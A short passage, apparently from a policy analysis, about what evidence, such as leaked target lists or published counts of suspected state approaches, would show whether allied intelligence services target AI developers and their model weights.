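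A leaked list of targets would be better evidence of an ally's intentions. If an allied service's list from 2024 or later included OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, it would show an interest in AI developers as clearly as the 1993 French list showed one in aerospace. Requests on the list for release dates and safety test results would suggest an interest in the companies' plans, while requests for server locations or the names of engineers with access to model weights would suggest preparations for theft.

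If a large leak from a capable allied service covered those years and included many foreign companies but no AI developers, the case for expecting allied services to spy on them would be much weaker.

Developers and American officials could provide some of the evidence without a leak by publishing yearly counts of suspected state approaches. The counts would give separate figures for adversaries, treaty allies and other partners, and for attempts to obtain plans, methods and weights. Outsiders could then check whether allied attempts increased after a cutoff like the one in June 2026, as the estimate predicts. If attempts did not increase, lawful access probably matters less to allied governments than the estimate assumes.
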